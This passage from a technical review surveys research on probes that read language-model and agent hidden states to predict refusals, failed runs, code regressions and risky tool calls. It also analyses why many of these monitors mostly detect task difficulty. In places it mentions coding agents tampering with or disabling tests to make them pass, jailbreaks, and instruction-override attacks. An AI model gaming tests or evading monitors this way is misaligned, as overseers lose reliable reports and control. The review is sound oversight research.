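The difficulty of the question and the quality of the text so far affect all the candidates, so the subtraction removes the effect shared across candidates. The result is close to Q − V, the quantity in the maximum-entropy formula.

Linear probes on the hidden state at the candidate token predicted Δv better than chance, mainly in the middle and late layers. They could also beat predictions based on the token's probability or identity. In a separate experiment, using the probes to choose tokens during generation made the model more likely to answer correctly.

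In the main dataset, the best and worst candidates at a given point differed by only 7.3 percentage points on average. With 128 continuations, the standard error of each value can be as large as 4.4 points, so some of these gaps are noise. Yang and colleagues left out pairs less than 8 points apart in their main comparison and tested the probes on problems they had not trained on. A probe cannot predict sampling noise on new problems, so the result is good evidence that hidden states distinguish better from worse next steps. It doesn't show that the model uses this information, because the experimenters chose the tokens.

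### Predicting behaviour with an error bound

Other probes predict what the model will do rather than how well it will perform. *Language Models Can Predict Their Own Behavior* (Ashok and May, 2025) trained linear probes on the hidden state at the last input token. The probes predicted which answer Llama 3.1 8B would give after reasoning, whether it would refuse, and whether its output would follow a required format.

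They wanted the probe to make a prediction only when it was likely to be right, so they used conformal prediction, which turns a classifier's scores into statements with a known error rate.

1. Set aside n examples that the probe has not trained on. For each one, compute a score of 1 minus the probability that the probe gave to what the model actually did.
2. Choose an acceptable error rate α and sort the scores. The threshold is the score at position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up.
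3. For a new input, keep every behaviour whose score is no higher than the threshold.

With 99 examples and an error rate of 10%, the threshold is the 90th-lowest score. If the new case comes from the same source as the examples, its score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined order. There is therefore at least a 90% chance that its score is no higher than the threshold, in which case the true behaviour is among those kept.

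In the experiments, Ashok and May used a slightly different rule: they chose the lowest confidence level at which at least 90% of the probe's predictions on the validation examples were correct, and let the model run normally whenever the probe was less confident. This is sensible, but the standard proof does not cover a cutoff chosen this way. In one test of whether the model would produce a required data format, the probe's accuracy on its confident predictions fell as low as 84%.

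The probe was confident enough to predict whether the model would refuse for 83% of prompts in a set of malicious and harmless requests, but for only about 15% in one set of answerable and unanswerable questions. On 27 text-classification datasets, using confident predictions in place of the model's written reasoning cut computation by 65% on average and lowered accuracy by at most 1.4 points. The abstract of the published version of *Language Models Can Predict Their Own Behavior* reports that a warning system built on the probes reduced successful jailbreaks by 91%. In a jailbreak, a user gets around a model's safety training.

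The probes were close to random at predicting whether the model would answer a multiple-choice question wrongly. Ashok and May suggest that a probe cannot detect an error when the model lacks the knowledge to recognise it. The value neurons also did poorly on multiple-choice science questions, with AUROCs between 0.59 and 0.66. Probes can often predict which answer a model will choose much better than whether that answer will be correct. In *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026), probes on five models predicted the final answer before any reasoning, with an AUROC of at least 0.98 on questions about anachronisms but only 0.69 to 0.88 on logic problems, where written reasoning helped most.

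An error bound also offers only limited protection. It covers the average error on cases like the examples, so it no longer applies when an agent starts doing a new kind of task. Even on familiar tasks, it does not limit the error on the rare cases an overseer cares about most. If 2% of runs involve tampering, a probe that always predicts honest work is right 98% of the time but misses all the tampering.

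### How well, but not what

A value readout is a single number, and actions with equal values can lead to very different outcomes. The reward used to train the probe determines what the number measures. For any probe trained on test results, a high score is no evidence that a coding agent's plan is safe, because the agent can also make the tests pass by tampering with them. A falling score is still a reason to check on the agent.

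A similar signal may affect behaviour more widely. *Reinforcement Learning in Language Models Recruits a Shared Functional Welfare Axis* (2026) describes language models trained in an emoji maze, where one symbol earned a reward and another a penalty. The researchers extracted one direction in the hidden states for rewarded paths and another for punished paths, and found that the two were nearly opposite. Adding the punishment direction to the hidden states during unrelated tasks made models express self-doubt, refuse, and repeatedly go back over their work. *Do bots feel bad?* (2026), a review of such evidence, notes that the directions had the same effects on models that had never trained in the maze. The researchers who ran the maze experiment interpret the directions as an estimate, already present before the maze training, of how well the system is doing relative to its goals.

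These effects are better evidence than the results of ablating value neurons, because the behaviour changed in ways that fit a belief that things are going badly. But the estimate still does not identify what the model expects to go wrong.

An overseer could learn more from two value probes trained on different rewards than from one. One probe would predict whether the agent's own copy of the tests will pass, and the other whether an untouched copy will. Both should give high scores for an honest repair that works and low scores for a failed one. If the agent is about to disable a test, only the score for its own copy should be high. Training the probes to give different scores would require recorded runs in which an agent had tampered with its tests.

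## Mid-2026: forecasting failed runs and side effects in working agents

In mid-2026, several groups trained probes on the hidden states of working agents. An agent's run offers more information to a probe than a single maths answer does, because every action returns evidence about how the task is going. Some groups wanted to stop runs that would fail anyway, while others wanted to know whether a coding agent's hidden states show that its next edits will break something.

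### Stopping a run early

In *Doomed from the Start*, Ruan, Huang and colleagues (2026) built a system that can abort an agent's run after any of its first six rounds. A round is one action by the agent and the environment's reply. Each of these rounds has a gate, made up of a probe and a threshold. The agent may continue only if the probe's failure score is below the threshold. The six gates together form an early-abort cascade.

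1. They collected complete runs and recorded whether each one succeeded.
2. For each round, they trained a linear probe on the hidden state at the last token of the agent's action. The probe used only runs that were still going and predicted whether they would eventually fail.
3. They set each gate's threshold so that a chosen share of successful runs would pass.
4. They tried many combinations of these shares and kept the one that saved the most computation while letting enough successful runs survive all six gates.

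Recall here means the share of runs that would have succeeded and that pass every gate. With a target of 90%, the cascade may abort up to one in ten of the runs that would have succeeded.

The thresholds depend only on successful runs, since aborting a failed run does no harm. Suppose that a gate should pass 95% of them. A threshold that passes exactly 95% of a small sample might pass fewer in future, so Ruan and colleagues used a Clopper–Pearson bound, a cautious estimate of the true pass rate. If k of n successful runs pass, the bound is the rate p for which

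P(at least k of n runs pass) = 0.05.

If all n runs pass, this becomes pⁿ = 0.05. A gate therefore needs at least 59 successful runs to support a pass rate of 95%, and with only 59, its threshold must let them all through. With 93, the threshold can stop one. If a gate has too few successful runs to support its rate, it aborts nothing.

### From six gates to one guarantee

A successful run has to pass every gate, so the share that gets through depends on how much the gates' rejections overlap as well as on each gate's pass rate. If two gates each pass 98% of successful runs, the cascade passes 98% when both reject the same runs and 96% when they reject different ones. With six such gates, recall could be anywhere from 88% to 98%.

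Ruan and colleagues therefore measured the recall of whole cascades. They allowed six possible pass rates at each gate, from 85% to 100%, which gives 6⁶ = 46,656 combinations. They tested them all on a separate set of tasks and considered only those whose recall was at least two percentage points above the target. If none qualified, the system aborted nothing.

The researchers added the two-point margin because some of the 46,656 combinations will look good by luck. In a check on one model, they repeated the procedure with 20 random divisions of the tasks. Recall on new tasks fell below the target in up to 12 of the 20 repeats without the margin, and in at most four with it.

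An operator who needs a formal guarantee can freeze the chosen cascade and test it once on fresh runs. The same bound applies, so n successful runs can certify a recall of at most

0.05^(1/n).

With 114 successful runs, the limit is about 0.974. However good the probes are, a target of 0.98 requires 149 successful runs and 0.99 requires 299. An agent that succeeds half the time would need about 300 attempts to produce 149 successes.

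These numbers assume that the cascade aborts none of the successful runs in the sample. If it aborts one, certifying 98% recall takes 236 successes. A cascade whose true recall is exactly 98% would fail the test on 149 successful runs about 95% of the time, so a cascade needs a true recall well above the certified figure to pass reliably. The certificate is optional, and the savings Ruan and colleagues report come from cascades that used only the margin.

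### What the cascade saved

The main experiments used two text environments. In TextCraft, the agent makes an item by following multi-step recipes. In WebShop, it searches a simulated shop and buys a product that matches a request. Three small open models each made 800 attempts per environment. The table gives the share of generated tokens that the cascade saved, next to the best result from a single gate.

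| Environment | Model | Cascade, 90% recall | Single gate, 90% recall | Cascade, 95% recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextCraft | Qwen-2.5-7B | 60.2% | 40.1% | 45.0% |
| TextCraft | Llama-3.2-3B | 34.7% | 22.0% | 17.2% |
| TextCraft | Qwen3-1.7B | 47.3% | 29.9% | 26.8% |
| WebShop | Qwen-2.5-7B | 35.9% | 19.2% | 20.6% |
| WebShop | Llama-3.2-3B | 24.7% | 2.8% | 13.6% |
| WebShop | Qwen3-1.7B | 54.9% | 8.3% | 41.5% |

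The signal appeared earlier in some settings than in others. For Qwen-2.5-7B in TextCraft, the probe had an AUROC of 0.86 after the first round. For Qwen3-1.7B in WebShop, it rose from 0.59 after the first round to 0.90 after the third. The search over pass rates can account for this by making the early gates lenient where the early signal is weak.

Ruan and colleagues also tried a cascade that used only the agent's visible behaviour: how probable its tokens were, how much it had written, and how many error messages it had received. At 95% recall, this cascade saved 9.9% of tokens for Qwen3-1.7B in WebShop, compared with 41.6% for the probes. For Qwen-2.5-7B in TextCraft, it saved 24.8%, compared with 42.2% for the probes. Adding the behavioural features to the probes did not help.

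This baseline is deliberately simple, and a better monitor might do well without hidden states. *Monitoring Web Agents Without Internal Signals* (2026), for example, describes a monitor that reads web agents' visible steps and learns from labels marking the first serious error that the agent never corrected. Measures of a model's uncertainty are unlikely to be enough on their own. *Last Step Matters* (2026) reports that such measures predicted little until the end of long research tasks, partly because agents changed course along the way.

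An early probe may also be detecting how hard the task is. Ruan and colleagues split their data by task, but a probe could still learn features that hard tasks share. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues point out that a predictor based on difficulty can score well without distinguishing failed from successful runs of the same task.

This matters for the guarantee because recall is an average over all successful runs. If a tenth of an agent's successes come from hard tasks, a cascade could abort all of those runs and still meet a 90% target. A user who mostly brings hard tasks would then see the agent always give up on them.

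Aborting runs also lowers the success rate unless the saved computation pays for something else. *Accurate Failure Prediction in Agents Does Not Imply Effective Failure Prevention* (2026) gives a condition for when intervening is worthwhile. Let p be the share of runs that would fail, r the share of those that an intervention rescues, and d the share of successful runs that it disrupts. The intervention raises the success rate if pr > (1 − p)d, or

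p > d / (r + d).

If r is 0.2 and d is 0.1, the agent has to fail more than a third of the time. Aborting a run rescues nothing by itself, so r is 0 and no failure rate is high enough. Retrying after an abort could change that, but Ruan and colleagues did not test retries. If the probes mainly detect hard tasks, a retry will probably fail too.

### Two results on ALFWorld

Ruan and colleagues used ALFWorld, a text game about household chores, as a harder test. For Qwen-2.5-7B, the probe's AUROC was 0.815 and the cascade saved 19.7% of tokens at the 90% target. For Qwen3-1.7B, the AUROC was 0.764 and the cascade saved only 4.3%. The smaller model had succeeded in just 106 of 477 attempts, too few to support strict gates, so the cascade aborted very few runs, as its designers intended.

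*Goal-Drift Probes* reports a much higher figure for the same game and a Qwen model of the same size. Its linear probes predicted failure three steps ahead with an AUROC of 0.989. On Llama-3-8B, they reached 0.97 to 0.98.

The biggest difference is probably when the probes take their readings. Ruan and colleagues counted forward from the start of a run and stopped at round six, while the drift probes counted back from the failure. In ALFWorld, an agent can be visibly stuck for a long time before a run officially fails. *RLAnything* (2026) includes a prompt for a language model to explain why an agent did not finish the task within the step limit, with looping and wrong exploration as example reasons. *Towards Autonomous Agents* (2024) describes agents that looked for an object where there was none and repeated the same action until they reached the 50-step limit. A probe only has to recognise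 the loop to predict failure three steps before the end of such a run.

The probes could also have predicted failure from the step number, since most runs that are still going near the limit will fail. The drift researchers checked for this by removing everything about the step number that a linear probe could read from the hidden states. The AUROC stayed at 0.939 or higher in every layer, so the probes were not relying only on the step number. They could still have been detecting loops, because repeated text also affects hidden states in ways unrelated to the step number. The researchers also found that different kinds of failure had similar directions, with cosines of at least 0.79, and interpreted this as a single "about-to-fail" axis. But a stuck agent might produce the same pattern whatever the reason it is stuck.

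The AUROC of 0.989 also fell on fresh data, to between 0.88 and 0.91 on two new collections of runs with different random seeds, and to between 0.88 and 0.90 on a separate set of about 970 runs. These figures are better to compare with 0.815, and reading the hidden states later in the run could easily explain the remaining gap. A direct comparison would apply both kinds of probe to the same runs at the same rounds.

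The probes learned to predict failure, which is not enough to show "goal drift". An agent may fail to find a cloth while still trying to find one. A warning three steps before the end of a 50-step run can save an operator at most 6% of the steps, but it would be much more useful if the agent were about to do something irreversible.

### What coding agents represent about a program

A coding agent can fail at its task or break code that worked before. In *Latent Programming Horizons*, Silva and colleagues tested for both across 22,714 runs. Two open models, Laguna-XS.2 and Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, worked on 500 tasks from SWE-bench Verified and 731 from SWE-bench Pro, a harder collection in several programming languages. For each of four program properties, the researchers trained probes at five of each model's 40 layers. The table shows the best layer's AUROC.

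| Property of the current program | Laguna, Verified | Qwen, Verified | Laguna, Pro | Qwen, Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It parses or compiles | 0.57 | 0.59 | 0.78 | 0.74 |
| It passes the benchmark's tests | 0.73 | 0.83 | 0.73 | 0.83 |
| Fewer tests fail than at the start | 0.71 | 0.81 | 0.72 | 0.84 |
| A test that used to pass now fails | 0.68 | 0.72 | 0.75 | 0.79 |

The last row measures side effects, which programmers call regressions. Most probes did best in the middle layers. The low scores for parsing on Verified may reflect a lack of negative examples, since more than 92% of the labels there were positive.

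The first layer is a useful comparison because the model has done very little processing by then. On Pro, probes for side effects scored 0.68 for Laguna and 0.71 for Qwen at layer 1, against 0.75 and 0.79 at their best layers. Much of what the probes detect on Pro may come from something simple, such as the programming language of the file. On Verified, the layer 1 probes were close to chance at 0.55 and 0.53, so the middle layers added much more.

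Silva and colleagues also trained probes on one benchmark and tested them on the other. For Qwen, a side-effect probe trained on Verified scored 0.75 on Pro, only 0.04 below a probe trained on Pro. The other side-effect transfers scored 0.62 to 0.67. Probes for passing the tests also transferred fairly well, scoring 0.65 to 0.78, but probes for parsing mostly scored close to chance. The successful transfers show that those probes had learned more than features specific to one benchmark.

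Another simple cue, which transfer would not expose, is whether the agent has edited anything yet. The researchers counted the original program as the first version, so hidden states from before the agent's first edit have labels too. By definition, no test has broken at that point and the number of failing tests has not fallen, so a probe can do better than chance by recognising this cue.

If half of the hidden states come from before the first edit, and 30% of the later ones come from programs with a broken test, a score of 0 before the first edit and 1 afterwards would have an AUROC of 0.79 for side effects. Yet that score would not distinguish harmful edits from harmless ones. Shuffling the labels, the control that Silva and colleagues used, would not reveal this problem, but testing the probes only on hidden states from after the first edit would.

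### Forecasting later edits

Silva and colleagues looked for forecasts by training separate probes to predict the program's properties k steps later, for values of k up to 50. The "latent programming horizon" is their term for how many steps ahead the probes can predict. They left out the last 50 steps of every run so that each value of k used the same hidden states. This restricted the main analysis to longer runs.

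For Laguna, the AUROC for passing the tests changed as follows.

| Steps ahead | Verified | Pro |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.77 | 0.82 |
| 25 | 0.55 | 0.65 |
| 50 | 0.52 | 0.60 |

The scores fell steeply over the first 25 steps and then levelled off. Predictions of side effects also improved as the predicted step got closer. The researchers concluded that coding agents anticipate programs they have not yet written, and compared this with the look-ahead in game-playing networks.

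However, the same numbers could arise even if the agent anticipates nothing. A program's label stays the same until the next edit, and the median run had 52 steps but only two edits. A test that is broken now will often still be broken ten steps later, so a probe that reads only the program's present state will seem to predict the future.

To see how large this effect could be, suppose that half of the labels are positive and that each has a chance q of being different k steps later. If a readout of the present state has an AUROC of A, its AUROC for the later state is

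0.5 + (1 − 2q)(A − 0.5).

On Pro, A is 0.82. If 27% of the labels change within 25 steps, the formula gives 0.65, which is what Silva and colleagues measured. The true rate of change may be different, and real labels change more often in one direction than the other. But the calculation shows that a score of 0.65 at 25 steps does not by itself establish a forecast.

Task difficulty could explain why the scores level off. A hard task is still hard 50 steps later, so a probe that detects difficulty will keep a small advantage however far ahead it predicts. Some programs are also easier to break than others, which would help a probe predict side effects in the same way.

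A stronger evaluation would use only hidden states from moments when every test that passed at the start still passes. The probe would have to rank runs that break something in the next ten steps above runs that do not. Comparing runs of the same task would remove the effect of task difficulty. A probe that only detected existing breakage could not do well, because there would be none to detect, so a good ranking would show that the probe forecasts breakage.

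Even then, the agent might not expect the breakage. An experimenter could test this by giving the agent a false note saying that no other code uses the function it is about to change. If the readout reflects what the agent expects, it should predict breakage less strongly with the note than without it, even when the agent makes the same edit and breaks the same tests.

Nobody has yet shown that these agents use the information either. Other researchers ran editing experiments on Sokoban networks, but Silva and colleagues leave that kind of experiment to future work.

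### Failure probes for robots

Robotics researchers also have trouble separating the prediction of a future failure from the detection of one that has already happened. They probe vision-language-action models, which take camera images and a written instruction and output a robot's movements. *Do VLAs Know They Will Fail?* (2026) traces this work back to SAFE, a 2025 system that learned to detect failures across many tasks from such a model's internal features.

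Earlier detectors often learned from every step of a failed run, including steps after the robot had dropped the object. Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing*, argue that this teaches a probe to recognize what happens after a failure. They marked when each failure began and removed everything after that point from the training data. Their probe is a small recurrent network that reads the sequence of hidden states, and one of its outputs is the type of failure, such as a bad grasp. On new tasks, it improved early detection by up to 30% over the strongest learned alternative.

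They also set the alarm threshold to limit both false alarms and missed failures. With high probability, at most a share α of successful runs set off an alarm, and the probe catches at least a share β of failures before they begin. Ruan and colleagues' cascade controls only the harm to successful runs, which makes sense when a missed failure only wastes tokens, but a robot's failure can injure someone. On tasks outside the calibration data, the false-alarm limit held in only 40% to 86% of certified trials, compared with at most 21% for the baselines.

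In *Early Warning Signals for OpenVLA Failure under Visual Distribution Shift*, Mahato and Ren (2026) covered part of the camera image with a black rectangle, which cut a simulated robot's success rate from 57% to 17%. Within the failed runs, a linear probe ranked the last 15 steps before failure above other steps with an AUROC of 0.972. A baseline that measured how much the robot's actions varied under small changes to the image did no better than chance.

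The tests used the same tasks, starting positions and random seed as the training runs, so Mahato and Ren describe the result as separating recorded steps, not predicting new failures. When they shifted the camera image instead of covering part of it, the AUROC fell to 0.689. On unaltered images, the probe raised an average of 3.32 warnings per run. Some of these may have been justified, since the robot failed in 43 of 100 of these runs, but an operator would still face several interruptions per task.

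A robot's uncertainty about its next movement may carry some of this signal. In *Interpretable Signals Reveal Failure-Relevant Representations in Vision-Language-Action Models*, Yang and Mokalla trained probes to read the direction of a robot's movement from the model's hidden states. The probes' confidence predicted failure better than the other signals they tested, including the model's attention to the image and probes for the state of the gripper.

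### The risk of the next tool call

Language-model agents act through tool calls, which can search the web, send a message or delete a file. In *Beyond the Black Box*, Tatsat and Shater (2026) trained probes to predict how risky each call would be before the agent made it. The probes used sparse-autoencoder features from two open models, GPT-OSS 20B and Gemma 3 27B, and classified each call as low, medium or high risk.

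The probes were right 90.3% of the time for GPT-OSS and 88.5% for Gemma. But most calls were low-risk, so always answering "low" would have been right 88.8% and 86.7% of the time. Of the 69 high-risk calls for GPT-OSS, the probe identified 49 and put 17 in the low tier. The Gemma probe identified 61 out of 89. The probes could help an overseer decide which calls to review first, but they would miss too many high-risk calls to be the only safeguard.

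These probes predict the kind of call, not what it will do. Tatsat and Shater assigned the risk tiers by keyword, counting lookups as low-risk and logins, external messages and dangerous commands as high-risk. In Gemma, the strongest features for high risk concerned passwords and accounts. *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use* (2026) shows that linear probes can read whether a model is about to call a tool, so the hidden states may reveal only which call is coming. To test whether they also represent its consequences, researchers would need cases where the same call has different results, such as deleting a file that has a backup and deleting one that doesn't.

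Other probes differ in how early they read the hidden states. *PRISM* (2026) uses the hidden state at the end of the input to predict whether the response will contain an unsafe call. That is early enough to prevent the call, but the probe gives the same score to every response sampled from that input, safe or unsafe. *The Calls are Coming from Inside the Model* (2026) probes for mistaken calls at the last token of a finished call. This probe can give different scores to responses from the same input, but by then an overseer could also read the call itself.

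*Agent MechSuits* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports up to 96.77% accuracy in predicting a command-line agent's harmful commands one step ahead. However, the test included only steps that came before harmful commands, so a probe that always predicted a harmful command would have scored 100%.

Two other papers found that such probes can fail outside the conditions they were built for. *Internal-State Probes Read the Situation, Not the Action* tested three ways of predicting harmful text or tool actions, each on a different model family. All three looked promising at first, but each failed a check of whether it generalised or was specific to the harmful action. In *Do Benign-Trained Hidden-State Probes Detect Tool Errors Under Adversarial Conditions?*, Bhandari (2026) trained probes on ordinary tool use by Qwen2.5-14B and tested them under several kinds of attack. When the attack overrode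 the system's instructions, three simple measures of the model's uncertainty detected wrong tool actions better than the hidden-state probe.

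## Autumn 2026: telling a failing run from a hard task

Researchers tested the failure probes of mid-2026 on collections of many different tasks, so a probe could score well just by recognising hard tasks. In October 2026, Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues compared each failed run only with successful runs of the same task by the same model. With this comparison, most predictors did little better than guessing early in a run.

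### Two tasks and twenty runs

Their example uses two repair tasks from Django, a web framework written in Python. One agent attempted each task ten times, solving the easy one nine times and the hard one once. Suppose a predictor scores each run by its task's failure rate, 0.1 for the easy task and 0.9 for the hard one, without using any information from the run itself.

The ten failed runs and ten successful runs form 100 pairs. A correct ranking counts as 1 and a tie as one half.

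| Failed run from | Successful run from | Pairs | Ranking | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard task | Easy task | 81 | Correct | 81 |
| Easy task | Easy task | 9 | Tie | 4.5 |
| Hard task | Hard task | 9 | Tie | 4.5 |
| Easy task | Hard task | 1 | Wrong | 0 |

The pooled AUROC is 90/100, or 0.900. Within each task it is 0.500, because all ten runs of a task have the same score. An overseer who stopped every run with a score of 0.9 would stop the hard task's only success along with its nine failures.

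### How little same-task pairs count

Pooled AUROC is a weighted average of two parts:

A_pool = w·A_within + (1 − w)·A_cross.

Here w is the share of pairs in which both runs come from the same task and model, A_within is the AUROC on those pairs, and A_cross is the AUROC on all the others. In the Django example, w is 0.18, A_within is 0.5 and A_cross is 81/82, or about 0.988, so the sum is 0.18 × 0.5 + 0.82 × 0.988 = 0.90. Tasks that the agent always solves or always fails form no same-task pairs, so they don't affect A_within.

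The weight w is smaller for benchmarks with more tasks, because each run then forms more pairs with runs of other tasks. For the Laguna runs that Silva and colleagues collected, with 500 tasks and ten attempts at each, w is 0.00068. If a probe on these runs improved from chance to perfect ranking within every task, and its ranking across tasks stayed the same, its pooled AUROC would rise by 0.00034. In a collection of 67,074 runs by the large model Qwen3-Coder-480B, w is 0.000034.

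Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues also scored each run by how often the same model had failed its other attempts at the task. These scores reached a pooled AUROC of 0.945 on 80,036 runs by three Llama models and 0.974 on the Qwen3-Coder runs. Published failure predictors often have AUROCs of 0.85 to 0.94, which a predictor can reach without any information about the current run.

### Why keeping tasks apart in training does not help

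Most researchers in this field split their data by task, which prevents memorisation. But hard tasks can resemble each other. They may have vague bug reports or involve many files, and a probe can learn these signs from the training tasks and recognise them in new ones. The test set also still contains many tasks, so nearly every pair that AUROC compares consists of runs from two different tasks.

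Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues tested EarlyEval, a published monitor, on tasks outside its training data and found a pooled AUROC of up to 0.72 before the agent had done anything. At that point every attempt at a task looks the same, so the within-task AUROC was exactly 0.5 and the pooled score reflected only differences between tasks. Removing this confound requires comparing several attempts at the same task.

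The comparison also has to be between runs of the same model. Shi and Assunção (2026), in *Hard Issue, Weak Model, or Bad Run?*, studied seven models that had each attempted the same 500 coding tasks once. Their predictors read the text of the run so far, without the model's name, and largely learned to recognise weak models. For two models attempting the same task, the predictors ranked the pair correctly 68% to 69% of the time when the weaker model failed and the stronger one succeeded, but only 42% of the time when the stronger model failed and the weaker one succeeded.

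### The hidden states of two coding agents

Hidden states might contain information about a run that isn't in its text. To check, Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues replayed Silva and colleagues' recorded runs through the two models that had produced them. They took the hidden state at the last token of the agent's first, third, fifth and tenth turns, at four layers, and trained linear probes to predict whether the run would fail.

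| | Laguna-XS.2 | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks with both outcomes | 142 | 174 |
| Mean within-task AUROC | 0.513 | 0.509 |
| Probes above chance after correcting for multiple tests | None | One, at 0.551 |

The method itself worked, since a probe scored 1.000 when the researchers planted the outcome in its input. Probes could also use the hidden states to identify the code repository almost perfectly and to explain up to 98% of the variation in run length.

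A much simpler predictor used only the number of tokens so far, the logarithm of that number, and the number of turns. On Laguna's runs, its pooled AUROC was 0.03 to 0.09 higher than the best probe's at each of the four turns, but its within-task AUROC was only 0.502 to 0.503. Length probably helps the pooled score because some tasks begin with longer bug reports and larger files, regardless of how the run turns out.

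These results are consistent with a weak early signal in the hidden states. With 142 tasks, the standard error of the within-task AUROC is 0.019. The test has an 80% chance of detecting an effect about 2.8 standard errors above chance, which is an AUROC of 0.554. A strong early signal in Laguna is therefore unlikely, but an AUROC of 0.53 remains possible.

The test also covered only two models and the first ten turns, about a fifth of a typical run. For Laguna, the researchers saved memory by leaving out every run longer than 16,000 tokens, though the median run in the whole collection is more than twice that long. They predicted only final failure, so Silva and colleagues' probes for side effects have not had a within-task test. Ruan and colleagues' early-abort probes used other environments and mostly smaller models, and those probes may capture more information about the run.

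### The same problem in mathematics

A month earlier, *It's the Problem, Not the Path* (Bulut, 2026) had reported a similar pattern in written reasoning. Bulut used a public collection in which a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model had attempted each of 128 maths problems 256 times. After only four tokens of the answer, a probe on the hidden states predicted success with a pooled AUROC of 0.849. Within the 22 problems that had enough successes and failures to test, the same probe's AUROC was 0.496, with a 95% interval from 0.466 to 0.527. It stayed close to chance at all ten points tested, up to token 512.

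The pooled score also fell as the answer continued, to 0.586 at token 16 and about 0.55 from token 32. Bulut attributes this to the first few hidden states still reflecting the question, information that fades as the model writes. Very few other attempts at a problem are needed to estimate its difficulty. On 192,315 answers by DeepSeek-R1, the results of the model's other attempts at the same problem predicted success with an AUROC of 0.873, even though 92% of the problems had only one other attempt.

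To look for a signal that the pooled probe had missed, Bulut subtracted each problem's average hidden state before training:

h′ = h − (average of h over all attempts at the problem).

This removes anything that is the same in every attempt, including the problem's difficulty. The new probe was at chance after four tokens, reached 0.556 after 32, and then fell to between 0.52 and 0.54. Probes trained separately on each problem did much better on three of the 22 problems, with AUROCs of 0.78 to 0.92 after four tokens. In two of those three, the failed answers were four to six times shorter than the successful ones because the model had answered without reasoning first. An early probe can therefore detect a failure that begins differently from a success, but most of the failures in this collection did not begin differently.

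### Later steps and weaker agents

The signal can grow as a run continues. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues followed 63,657 Llama runs that all lasted at least ten turns, so each turn's result came from the same runs. The within-task AUROC of a predictor based on text and behaviour rose from 0.509 after one turn to 0.598 after ten. But on the Qwen3-Coder runs, it stayed between 0.49 and 0.50 from the second turn to the twentieth.

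The difference may come from how capable the models are. In a third collection with 17 models, within-task AUROC fell as capability rose, with a rank correlation of −0.662. It was 0.832 for the weakest model, and 0.444 and 0.490 for the two strongest. The figures for single models are very uncertain because each has only about 60 same-task pairs. The trend also appeared among the Llama models, where the AUROC after ten turns was 0.636 for the smallest and 0.569 for the largest. If the trend holds more widely, monitors will be least informative about the most capable agents.

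Finished answers contain more information than early ones. In *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Yuan, Su and colleagues (2026) trained probes on the hidden state at the end of a maths answer. For four models, wrong answers had average error scores 0.13 to 0.69 standard deviations higher than right answers to the same problem. If the scores follow bell curves of equal width, this corresponds to within-task AUROCs of about 0.54 to 0.69, well below the pooled 0.95 for their best-studied model. *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (2026) also reports a drop, from 0.81 to 0.73, after its controls.

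Yuan and colleagues also ran a practical test of within-task ranking, using a probe to choose the best of 12 answers to the same problem. For a 3-billion-parameter model, the probe's choices were 62% accurate, compared with 56% for a random choice and 75% for a majority vote. For a 7-billion-parameter model, the probe did slightly worse than a random choice. Yuan and colleagues count this among their evidence that the error signal does not cause the model's mistakes. But a signal can rank finished answers well without causing the mistakes in them.

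Coding monitors can be designed to use evidence from the run itself. In *Fail-Fast, Restart-Smart*, Wang, Lyu and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model to read the agent's latest steps. Part of the training used pairs of successful and failed runs of the same task at a similar stage, so task difficulty could not explain which run had failed. The monitor raises no alarm during the first 20 steps. Removing the latest steps from its input lowered the share of failures it caught from 58% to 45%, at a setting meant to stop 15% of successful runs. The monitor therefore depends on what happens during the run, although the latest steps can also show that a task is hard.

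An error early in a run may be hard to recognise at the time. *Failure as a Process* (2026) examined 1,184 failed runs by command-line coding agents and found that the decisive error came after a median of seven steps. A monitor caught 18.2% of failures, and 28.8% when it also had the task's requirements.

### What aborting is worth

Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues tested the practical value of these signals by replaying recorded runs under a fixed token budget. At each step, a policy chose a task and received one of that task's recorded runs at random. The run's tokens counted against the budget, and the goal was to solve as many different tasks as possible before the budget ran out.

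The simplest policy took the tasks in turn. A better one favoured tasks with a high chance of success per token. Its starting estimates came from another model's results, and it updated them after each attempt. With 2 million tokens on Qwen's coding runs, taking turns solved 53 tasks and the better policy solved 162. An ideal policy, given Qwen's true success rates, solved 173. Difficulty estimates are therefore very useful for allocating computation. The comparison somewhat favours the better policy, because it was given the average number of tokens each task used in advance.

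Aborting runs did not help. On Laguna's runs, a policy that only stopped runs after five turns solved 17 to 49 fewer tasks than the policy that chose between tasks, and did no better than taking turns. With the monitor added, the better policy solved 0.6 to 4.2 fewer tasks, which is within the noise.

The researchers then simulated monitors of different quality. With a budget of 10 million tokens, a monitor improved on good task selection only when its within-task AUROC reached about 0.84, and with 5 million the threshold rose to 0.93. The real early monitors scored 0.50 to 0.55. On the Qwen3-Coder runs, even a perfect monitor made no difference until the budget reached 25 million tokens.

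A simple calculation helps explain why the requirement is so high. Let s be the agent's success rate and c the share of a run's cost that still lies ahead when the monitor decides. Let t be the share of failing runs that it stops, and f the share of successful runs that it stops. Stopping runs produces more successes per token only if

t / f > (1 − cs) / (c(1 − s)).

If 80% of a run's cost is still to come and the agent succeeds half the time, the monitor must stop failing runs at 1.5 times the rate of successful ones to break even. If the agent succeeds 90% of the time, the ratio must be above 3.5. A policy that picks easy tasks leaves few failures to stop, so false alarms waste more than the monitor saves. With normally distributed scores, a monitor with an AUROC of 0.55 that stops 5% of successful runs stops only about 7% of failing ones, a ratio of 1.4, which is too low in both cases.

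Wang and colleagues report better results for their later alarms. On one Qwen model, a monitor set to stop about 5% of successful runs also stopped 30.5% of failing ones and saved 20.4% of all tokens, compared with 11.4% for a rule based only on the number of steps. These savings are measured over a mixture of tasks. If most of the stopped runs came from hard tasks, an operator might save as much by giving those tasks fewer tokens from the start. Wang and colleagues ran each test task several times, so one could use their data to measure how much of the saving remains among runs of the same task.

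### Predicting a failure and preventing it

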